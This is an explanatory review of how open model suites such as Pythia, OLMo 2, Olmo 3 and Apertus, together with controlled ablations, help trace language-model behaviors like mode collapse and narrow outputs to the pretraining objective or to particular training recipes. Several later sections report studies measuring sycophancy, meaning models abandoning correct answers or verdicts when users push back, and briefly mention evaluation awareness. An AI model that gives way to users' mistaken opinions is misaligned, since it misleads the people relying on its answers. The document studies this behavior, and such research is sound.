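# How open model suites and controlled ablations trace a language model's behavior to its training objective or its training recipe

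## What does it mean for a behavior to come from the objective or from one recipe?

Developers shape a language model's behavior only indirectly, by choosing a training objective and a recipe. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. The recipe is everything else: the data and their order, the architecture, the optimizer, the sequence of stages, and the fine-tuning methods and rewards. When a model does something nobody planned, such as endorsing a user's mistake or giving one stock answer to every open question, the cause may be the objective or the recipe. Nearly all language models share the same pretraining objective, while recipes differ between companies and from year to year. A behavior that comes from the objective can therefore be expected in later models, while one that comes from a particular recipe may disappear by the next release.

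The main way to tell the two apart is an ablation, which compares training runs that differ in one component. The biggest risk is a confound, a second difference between the runs that could explain the result just as well.

### The training pipeline

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network), and their training pipeline is fairly typical.

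Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model reads a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the average error of these predictions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the actual token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave that token, given all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, while one with a probability of one percent adds 4.6. The optimizer changes the weights a little after each batch of text to lower the average.

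This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so it penalizes unwarranted confidence, at least on prompts like those in the data. Suppose that in the training text, each of the 101 integers from 0 to 100 follows a request for a random integer in that range equally often. A model that spreads its probability evenly then has an expected loss of 4.62 on that token. A model that puts half its probability on a single number and divides the rest evenly has an expected loss of 5.25.

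Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. For Olmo 3, it lasts 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining run, and uses a selected mix rich in mathematics, code and question answering. About 6 percent of the mix is instruction data, and about 8 percent is reasoning traces, which are worked solutions mostly generated by other AI models. A short further stage on long documents completes the base model, which is the model before it is trained to be an assistant. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

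Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, usually in these steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, normally with the next-token loss again. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned mostly from responses that two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had generated.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same series. Imitating the large model's responses directly had made Olmo 3 worse; training on the contrast made it better.
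- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers, which a program then checks. In Olmo 3 a correct mathematical answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training compares each answer with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, another language model gives the score.

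DPO and RLVR have their own objectives, but they belong to the recipe because developers choose whether and how to use them. "The objective" on its own means the pretraining loss.

### Two counterfactual claims

$B(O, R)$ is how often a behavior occurs in a model trained with objective $O$ and recipe $R$. A behavior is objective-rooted if $B$ stays about the same when $R$ varies and $O$ is fixed, and changes when $O$ varies and $R$ is fixed. It is recipe-rooted if changing one choice within $R$ makes it appear or disappear while $O$ and the other choices stay fixed. Both are claims about training runs that may never have taken place, so examining one finished model cannot settle them.

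A behavior can be called objective-rooted only relative to a range of recipes, because no behavior appears under every conceivable recipe. For example, a model trained only on weather tables will not flatter anyone. The useful range is the set of recipes that developers might plausibly adopt. Any behavior can look recipe-rooted if the range is wide enough, or objective-rooted if the comparison covers only three near-identical models.

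Olmo 3 shows how much a recipe can change under a fixed objective. The 7B model's combined score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after midtraining, and both stages used the next-token loss. But that comparison mixes the effects of new data, additional training and a different learning-rate schedule (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). To judge single datasets, Ettinger and colleagues continued training on 10 billion tokens, half from the candidate dataset and half ordinary web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. With one set of multiple-choice questions, which a model had rewritten from Reddit threads, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about 3 points higher than in the web-only run. Both runs received the same amount of training, so the difference can be read counterfactually,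 as the effect of replacing half the web text with those questions.

The factors one would like to vary singly are these:

- the objective, for instance predicting hidden words in the middle of a passage instead of the next token;
- the data, both their sources and their proportions;
- the architecture, such as how far back each layer of the network can look;
- the optimizer and its settings;
- scale, meaning the number of parameters and of training tokens;
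- the data order and the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

In practice, the choices that make up a recipe tend to change together. The two sizes of Olmo 3 are not quite a clean test of scale, because the 32B model also had twice the peak learning rate and twice the batch size of the 7B model, stopped pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion, and received twice as much long-document training. A difference between models also has to be larger than the variation between random seeds to count. Two parallel midtraining runs of the 32B model, which seem to have differed only in their random choices, ended 1.4 points apart on the mathematics composite.

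### Cases that fit neither label well

Some behaviors are common to most models because of what people write. The loss trains a model to match its text, whatever that text contains, and most developers use much the same public web. If web authors who need an arbitrary number choose 42 more often than chance, a well-trained base model should too. Strictly speaking, this habit comes from the recipe, because the data are part of the recipe and a model trained on a corpus without the habit wouldn't learn it. For forecasting, though, it is more like a behavior that comes from the objective, because no developer is likely to remove the relevant text. It would still be a mistake to attribute the habit to next-token prediction, since nothing in the loss formula requires 42, and someone who did so might try to remove the habit by changing the loss.

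Other behaviors depend on two factors together. Ettinger and colleagues describe a known problem in RLVR research: when midtraining data contain the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise test scores as much as correct ones. A researcher who varied only the rewards would conclude that almost any reinforcement learning improves reasoning, while one who varied only the midtraining data would attribute the gain to the data. The gain depends on both the leaked questions and the later training, so neither can be singled out as the real cause. Many open models are published without their midtraining data, so outsiders cannot rule out a leak. Ettinger and colleagues released theirs and removed overlapping questions from the reinforcement-learning set.

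Each root leads to different expectations:

| Root of the behavior | In base models | With other data mixtures | With other fine-tuning methods | With another pretraining objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | Present | Persists | Persists, though sometimes hidden | Changes or disappears |
| Widely shared human text | Present | Persists unless the mixture lacks that text | Persists, though sometimes hidden | Persists if the text is the same |
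| One developer's pretraining or midtraining data | Present only in that developer's models | Disappears | Persists, though sometimes hidden | Probably persists |
| One developer's post-training | Absent or rare | Persists if the pretraining mixture changes; may disappear if the fine-tuning data change | Disappears if the method was the cause | Probably persists |

A tendency from pretraining can be "hidden" because post-training suppressed it, so its absence from a finished assistant is weak evidence against a root in the objective. Its presence in base models is also weak evidence for one, since the top three rows all allow it. Only the last column separates the objective from shared human text, and filling it takes the most compute because it requires pretraining a model again from the start. The table has no row for a behavior with two joint causes, which disappears when either cause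 is removed, wherever in the pipeline the two occur.

### A misattribution: text-davinci-002

In November 2022 the pseudonymous forum author janus, then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Janus used "mode collapse" to mean a drastic narrowing of what a model would write.

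The post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 returned almost the same noncommittal paragraph on every attempt, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99 percent. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily toward 97. When janus rewrote part of an answer by hand, the continuation usually returned to the same ending. Making the sampling more random did not restore variety before the text became incoherent.

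It was reasonable to suspect RLHF. The next-token loss penalizes unwarranted confidence, as the random-integer arithmetic shows, so a near-certain answer to an open question looks like the result of some other objective. Reinforcement learning was also known to narrow outputs. And janus could cite models that had actually been trained against a learned reward, including one that OpenAI had pushed too far toward positive sentiment, whose stories all ended at wedding parties.

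But text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. janus learned this from several sources after publication, changed the title and put a correction at the top of the post, noting that nobody had contradicted the claim in months of conversations with dozens of people about the model. The confusion can be traced to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which named RLHF as the core technique behind the company's new models and added in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI's later index of its models, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), identifies that method as FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

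The argument from the loss therefore had a gap. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the next-token loss, which favors varied predictions only where the data are varied. On a small set of top-rated answers in one approved style, the same loss favors narrow predictions. That would explain the paragraph about bugs. It explains the 97 less well, unless the narrowing spread well beyond the examples, as janus suspected.

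A second flaw in comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 was that the base model changed along with the fine-tuning. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a later base model whose training data included billions of lines of code.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 did not recur. On some prompts the base model, davinci, was the least varied of the three, and it also reproduced one of janus's stranger examples, a story that kept ending with the narrator walking out. The follow-up's suggested explanation is that RLHF usually penalizes drifting from the starting model's probabilities, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. Including that penalty is also a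 recipe choice, since Ettinger and colleagues left it out of their reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.

The follow-up does not rule out RLHF as a cause. It tested only a handful of prompts, mostly about random numbers, and its postscript notes that GPT-4's probabilities became less well calibrated after RLHF. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when asked for poems, and pointed out that a model can vary its wording at every token and still reach the same outcome each time. Measuring the spread of next-token probabilities would miss that. The behavior janus saw in text-davinci-002 was real, but the cause given in the title was a guess about a training process that only OpenAI could inspect.

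Outsiders could not run the missing comparison of two fine-tuning methods on the same base model and data, because OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the data. Fully open models, which come with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, have since made closer comparisons possible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used Olmo 3 and found that the stage at which variety disappears varies with the training data. Earlier work had attributed the loss to single methods.

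## What do fully open model suites release?

The comparisons a researcher can make depend on what the developer has published. With an API-only model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users exchange text with the model. Users can compare one version with the next but cannot know what changed, which is how many people came to blame RLHF for the narrow answers of text-davinci-002. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the most capable models are available only through an API.

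The developer of an open-weight model publishes the finished weights, so anyone can run the model, examine its internal activity and fine-tune it. They can also compare the assistant with its base model if both are public, but some companies release only the assistant. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base model. Developers usually keep the training data private as well. Without the data, an outsider cannot tell whether a base model that flatters its users learned to do so from ordinary web pages or from assistant-like text that the developer added in midtraining.

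A fully open release adds the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can then search the training text for examples of a behavior, find the checkpoint at which it appears, and repeat a stage with one thing changed. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), an essay from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the later training stages of a small OLMo 2 model, using the institute's original commands for the reinforcement learning.

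Some releases are open only from post-training onward. Tülu 3, also from the Allen Institute, has public fine-tuning data and a checkpoint for each stage, but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. Researchers can therefore use Tülu 3 to swap fine-tuning methods, but not to trace the source of a tendency that Llama already had.

### Pythia: one data order at eight sizes

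The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for experiments more than for everyday use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, set three requirements for a scientific suite and found no earlier suite that met them all:

- Public access: the models are public, and so are the data behind them.
- Training provenance: intermediate checkpoints are available, every model sees the data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had seen by then.
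- Consistency across scale: the sizes span several orders of magnitude and share their design decisions, which stay reasonably close to common practice for large models.

Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each run covered 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, one every 1,000 steps, and ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. GPT-Neo, the best-documented earlier suite in Biderman and colleagues' comparison, had at least 30 checkpoints per model.

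A script rebuilds the exact batches in order. If a behavior is absent at step 60,000 and present at step 61,000, a researcher can search the 2.1 billion tokens of text in between, or alter them and restart training from the earlier checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on gendered pronouns, and also used the suite to study memorization and the effect of word frequency.

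Because models of every size see the training data in the same order, a difference between the 1.4B and 12B models at step 60,000 cannot come from the data. The learning rate also changes with size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, so the difference isn't purely an effect of size. Biderman and colleagues otherwise put consistency ahead of quality. They gave every size the same batch size and the same arrangement of components within each layer, although both choices were widely thought to be bad for small models. The small models still did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

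Because all eight sizes see the training text in the same order, a behavior that they all acquire at around the same step could come from the amount of training or from the particular text at that point. Only a run with a different order can separate the two causes. PolyPythias, a later extension, provides such runs for the smaller sizes.

Comparing the two versions of the Pile also needs care, because only the models trained on the deduplicated version repeat part of their corpus. Removing near-duplicates shrinks the corpus to 207 billion tokens, so those models reach its end at about step 98,700 and then go through nearly half of it again. The models trained on the full Pile, at 334 billion tokens, stop before the end. After step 98,700, the two sets of models therefore differ in how much text they have trained on twice, as well as in how many near-duplicates their corpus contains. Biderman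 and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing duplicates and no evidence that the second pass did harm.

Pythia contains only base models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number used for Olmo 3. It remains useful for studying pretraining. EleutherAI still hosts the shuffled data, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used to train new models with 31 million parameters.

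### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3: a checkpoint for each stage

The Allen Institute's models offer a much fuller record for studying the behavior of assistants. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and there is also a 1B version. The release includes the pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95 percent of it from the web, along with the midtraining mix, the data for SFT, DPO and RLVR, the training logs and thousands of checkpoints. The 1B model also has closely spaced checkpoints from early training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000.

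Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining several times with different random data orders and averaged the resulting weights to get a better final model. The 7B model had three runs of 50 billion tokens, and the 13B and 32B models each had three of 100 billion and one of 300 billion. The separate runs also show how much data order affects scores. Ettinger and colleagues report 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8 for the three 7B runs on their mathematics composite, so a one-point gap between two midtraining recipes would be weak evidence that one is better.

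OLMo 2 is less suitable than Pythia for studying the effect of model size. The peak learning rate is 0.0003 for the 7B model, 0.0009 for the 13B and 0.0006 for the 32B, and the 32B model uses a different form of attention. Post-training also differs. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), every size went through one round of RLVR on mathematics and instruction following, and then the 13B model had two more rounds and the 1B model one more, all on mathematics alone. A behavior found only in the 13B model could come from any of these differences.

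Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. For each stage of base training, Ettinger and colleagues released the mix of tokens they trained on and the larger pool they drew it from, so researchers can build different mixes from the same sources. The pools hold 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for the long-document stage. Groups with less computing power can use sample mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining.

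After base training, the lineage splits into three branches. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, and exist only at 7B. The layout is as follows:

```
Base
├── Think-SFT
│   ├── Think-DPO ─── Think (after RLVR)
│   └── Instruct-SFT ─── Instruct-DPO ─── Instruct (after RLVR)
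└── RL-Zero (math, code, instruction following, general, or a mix)
```

Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT rather than from the base model, although the list of checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) goes directly from the base model to Instruct-SFT. In a test at 7B, starting from Think-SFT raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The starting point isn't apparent from the finished answers, which are short and contain no remnants of reasoning traces. But a habit that is absent from the base model and present in Instruct-SFT may come from either of two fine-tuning datasets, and a researcher has to check Think-SFT for the habit before attributing it to the second.

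Comparing Think with Instruct also mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues describe how the DPO stages of both branches draw on the same pool of prompts, but the Instruct data add longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. To discourage wordiness, Ettinger and colleagues also filtered the Instruct branch's chat pairs so that the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens, which any study of wordiness in the two branches would need to take into account.

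The RL-Zero models are closer to a controlled experiment because they all start from the same base model and differ in their prompts and rewards. Ettinger and colleagues released them partly so that others could study how the base model's data affect reinforcement learning, which is impossible when those data are secret.

Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Roughly 47 of those days went to the base model and 9 to post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes most of the research behind the recipe and another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs for the later 3.1 version. It also excludes generating synthetic data, which took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Few outside groups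 could afford to pretrain such a model again with one thing changed, though many could repeat a fine-tuning stage.

### Other suites and additions in 2026

LLM360, a project associated with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, applies Pythia's idea of provenance to larger models. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65B model released with its exact sequence of training data, divided into chunks that match the checkpoints, and with logs of incidents such as sudden jumps in the loss. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) included two earlier LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, because both have 7 billion parameters but were trained on very different data, mostly natural language for Amber and a code-heavy mix for Crystal. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a newer 70B model released with its full training history. Ettinger and colleagues scored this model after each of five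 base-training stages, and its composite mathematics score rose from 46.1 to 72.8 over those stages.

Marin began at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now leads its development. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports that Marin's definition of "open" includes all discussions and the results of failed experiments. Most developers discard failed runs, although a failed run that differs from a successful one in a single setting is already an ablation.

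Apertus comes from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS. The first version, from September 2025, consists of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. Version 1.5, described in October 2026, continues training both models on text, images and audio. Xu and colleagues count "values" among the things a fully open project should publish, and their release includes a charter of principles that guided the last stages of training. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the final models.

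The most useful part of Apertus 1.5 for tracing behavior to a training stage is its set of post-training checkpoints. Its post-training runs RLVR before DPO, the reverse of the order in Olmo 3. If the same change appears during DPO in both families, DPO's position in the sequence is less likely to explain it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two families differ in almost everything else.

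*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a much closer comparison. Its 7B model has nearly the same training configuration as Olmo 3 7B, but three of every four layers replace attention over a limited window with a recurrent component, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The model reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU with 49 percent fewer tokens. This is a rare test of architecture at this scale. The comparison is cleanest right after pretraining, because in later stages Merrill and colleagues also doubled the midtraining batch size, averaged two midtraining runs where Olmo 3 7B had one, and used twice as much long-document training.

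*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents another fully open model, which the chip company AMD released in September 2026 with checkpoints from every major training stage. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. The Allen Institute had not announced a successor to Olmo 3 by November 2026, but in October it released new training software for sparse models like this one.

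| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining data | Checkpoints | Post-training stages | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | The Pile, with and without near-duplicates; 300B tokens | 154 per model | None | One; more for small sizes in PolyPythias |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Mostly web text; about 4T to 6.6T tokens from 7B up | Thousands across the family | SFT, DPO, RLVR | One for pretraining; three or four midtraining runs from 7B up |
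| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Web text, code and academic PDFs; 5.5T to 5.9T tokens | Throughout base training; steps within RLVR | SFT, DPO and RLVR (Think, Instruct); RLVR only (RL-Zero) | One for pretraining; one midtraining run at 7B, two at 32B |
| LLM360 K2-V2 | 70B | 15T tokens over five stages | Throughout base training | SFT | One |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | 15T tokens of text, then 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) with images and audio | Major intermediate steps; each post-training stage | SFT, RLVR, DPO; a further charter stage at 8B | One |
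| Marin | 8B, 32B | 12.7T (8B) and 6.5T (32B) tokens | Several phases of base training | SFT (8B) | One |

### What is still missing

The last column is the weakest. For models larger than Pythia's smaller sizes, suites typically include only one pretraining run per model, so nobody knows how often a second run with the same recipe would produce the same behavior. The repeated midtraining runs help only partly, because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

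Checkpoint coverage is uneven across post-training stages. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B Think through 13 intermediate RLVR checkpoints but had only one checkpoint each from SFT and DPO. With one checkpoint per stage, a study can show that something changed during DPO, but not whether it changed early, late or gradually.

For RLVR, the published data consist of the prompts. The list of artifacts in the Olmo 3 paper does not include the rollouts, which are the answers that the model wrote during training and that earned the rewards. Without them, it is hard to check whether a behavior spread because it was rewarded or because it occurred alongside something else that was. Sampling new answers from a saved checkpoint only approximates the rollouts, because Ettinger and colleagues updated the weights while answers were still in progress, so one answer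 could come from several successive versions of the model.

Developers also select which checkpoints to release. For the 32B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in SFT. For Instruct, they chose the final DPO checkpoint partly by "vibe tests", in which people tried the models and judged how they behaved. A trait could come from that choice rather than from the training data, and researchers could not tell this from the public datasets.

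Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include many responses from Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT models, which also limits how far researchers can trace its behavior. A researcher can trace a turn of phrase to a particular example, but if GPT-4.1 generated that example, the researcher can't determine why GPT-4.1 used the phrase.

Successive training stages differ in several ways at once, so even a complete set of checkpoints is not an ablation. For this reason, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which used the public stages of OLMo 2 7B, calls its comparisons observational and does not attribute the changes to any one training objective. None of these suites includes two models that differ only in their pretraining objective.

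## What does comparing a base model with its post-trained version show?

The simplest way to find where a behavior comes from is to measure it in a base model and in the assistant trained from that model. Many open models have public weights for both, so researchers can run this test without training anything. Finding the behavior in the base model suggests that it comes from the pretraining objective, while finding it only in the assistant suggests that it comes from post-training. Either inference can be wrong, and how a researcher prompts the two models can also change the result.

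### Behaviors that the base model already shows

A behavior in the base model may come from its training text rather than from the objective. The text may include forum users agreeing with each other, instruction examples that the developer added in midtraining, or answers from other AI models.

Midtraining data may explain part of the sycophancy in Olmo 3, meaning its tendency to give way to a user's opinion without new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Each test opens with an account of something the user did and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", that the researchers wrote into the assistant's turn. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is how much the probability of abandoning the first verdict rises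 when the user disagrees instead of making a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, it was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which adds instruction data. Someone who tested only the finished base model, which scores 0.54, could easily attribute the tendency to next-token prediction, even though it more than doubled when the recipe changed and the loss function stayed the same.

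The instruction data seem the most likely cause, but midtraining also changes the rest of the mix and the learning rate. The first version of Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix. Huang and Cai found that its score still stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until SFT, so such text is evidently not enough in every recipe.

AI-written text in the pretraining data is another possible source. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on prompts with misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had known the right answer switched to the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training, and three other families showed a similar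 contrast. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, switching 5,580 times as a base model and about 3,680 times after post-training. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation that their comparison can't test. Pretraining data may include AI-written text even if the developer adds none, because recent web pages contain chatbot answers.

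### Behaviors that only the assistant shows

A base model may have a tendency without showing it under the prompt a researcher happens to use. Researchers can check for such a tendency by looking at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. In Olmo 3 7B, the directions formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, and adding them to the activations of the finished Instruct model still changed its behavior. This doesn't show that the base model flatters people by default, because a model has to represent flattery to predict what flattering characters write.

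Other studies compare the effects of the same internal components before and after post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, in Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Picking heads for their strength in the post-trained model tends to exaggerate the difference, but these heads already had some of that effect in the base model.

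Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on base-model activations to predict which prompts would later mislead the assistant. They repeated the test with the cues removed to account for some questions being harder than others. For most cues, the base activations added almost nothing beyond question difficulty, but they added a clear signal when the user suggested a wrong answer outright. So the base models registered explicit suggestions, even though they seldom acted on them. The same question of whether post-training created the behavior or exposed it applies to evaluation awareness and cognitive biases that surface only after tuning.

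### When the answer and the internal state disagree

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separated what a model represents from what it answers. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In the main task, a model reads a German text and judges whether a human or an AI wrote it. Its score for each text is the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock summarizes how well the scores separate the two kinds of text as

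$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, and $z$ converts a probability to a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance. A $d'$ of 1 means that the AI text scores higher in about 76 percent of pairs, and a negative $d'$ means that the model tends to rank the texts backwards.

Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, had a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. But the models' own answers often scored near zero, and some scored far below it, such as post-trained Qwen3 8B's −1.01 on the newspaper segments. With the same plain prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six families was −0.34, with a 95 percent interval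 from −0.56 to −0.11. In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the drop on the textbook summaries appeared at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain usable information about who wrote the text, but it doesn't prove that the model had inferred the author. A classifier given only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe.

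Several base models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Yet probes of the models' internal activations could tell almost perfectly, in every model, whether the statements were true. Post-training fixed the answers, so a researcher who looked only at those might have concluded that it taught these models to understand negation.

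In a controlled study, Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, adding about 2,000 short judgments of news texts in most runs. When these judgments correctly labeled the texts as human or AI writing, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but reversed on the chat messages. Some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in the chats, and the model appears to have applied the news rule there too. A small change in fine-tuning data can therefore determine which way a model uses information it already has.

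The OLMo 2 study *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found a similar gap in a simple memory task. The prompt pairs several names with task words, adds filler text and then asks for the word paired with one of the names. The 7B base model failed 194 times out of 400. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy rose from 79 to 95 percent at SFT and then leveled off. Even before SFT, a probe could recover the right word much more often than the model gave it, but the rise in probe accuracy suggests that the internal state changed as well.

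Two problems complicate such comparisons. First, when a probe finds the correct answer but the model gives a wrong one, the information may still have reached the output. Suppose a model always gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −2 or −1 depending on which option is correct. It will always choose option 0, yet the right answer can be read from option 1's score. Second, a probe can become less accurate as the model changes, even if the model still holds the information. During reinforcement learning on code, a probe fitted to the Olmo 3 base model fell from 86 to 71 percent accuracy, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79 percent. Part of the apparent forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the old probe and the changed model.

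Failures fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, but comparing successive stages doesn't establish why. The cause could be the new data, the additional training or the practice at answering questions. Outsiders can't yet rerun the analysis in full because the public release lacks the raw results and the analysis script.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A base model continues text rather than replying to messages as an assistant does, so it may reasonably follow a question with an answer, another question or the rest of an exam paper. A fair comparison gives both models identically worded questions, checks that both are answering them, and accounts for each model's prior confidence in its answer.

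The most visible difference is the chat template, which wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking. These markers appear throughout an assistant's fine-tuning data, while a base model's training data may contain few of them. In Laubrock's results for Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, the base model scored +1.64 with a plain prompt, and the post-trained model scored +0.68 with the same prompt and +0.27 with its chat template. Testing each model only in its usual format would show a drop of 1.37, of which 0.41 came from the template.

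The same prompt may still suit one model better than the other, so it is safest to test both formats. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 checkpoints from five lineages in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The template neither created nor removed the sycophancy they measured, though it affected some details.

Base models also fail to follow the answer format. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) filtered out base-model outputs in which the model made up its own questions. That is sensible, but the base model's score then covers only cases in which it behaved somewhat like an assistant.

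Many researchers avoid this problem by comparing the log probabilities of the permitted answers instead of reading what the model writes. But they may then be comparing two answers the model would hardly ever give. Laubrock therefore excluded conditions in which the permitted answers together had less than 30 percent of the probability. This ruled out the two Gemma 3 base models on the negated statements, at 18 and 25 percent. The order of the options also matters. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89 percent of the chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other, so Laubrock averages over both.

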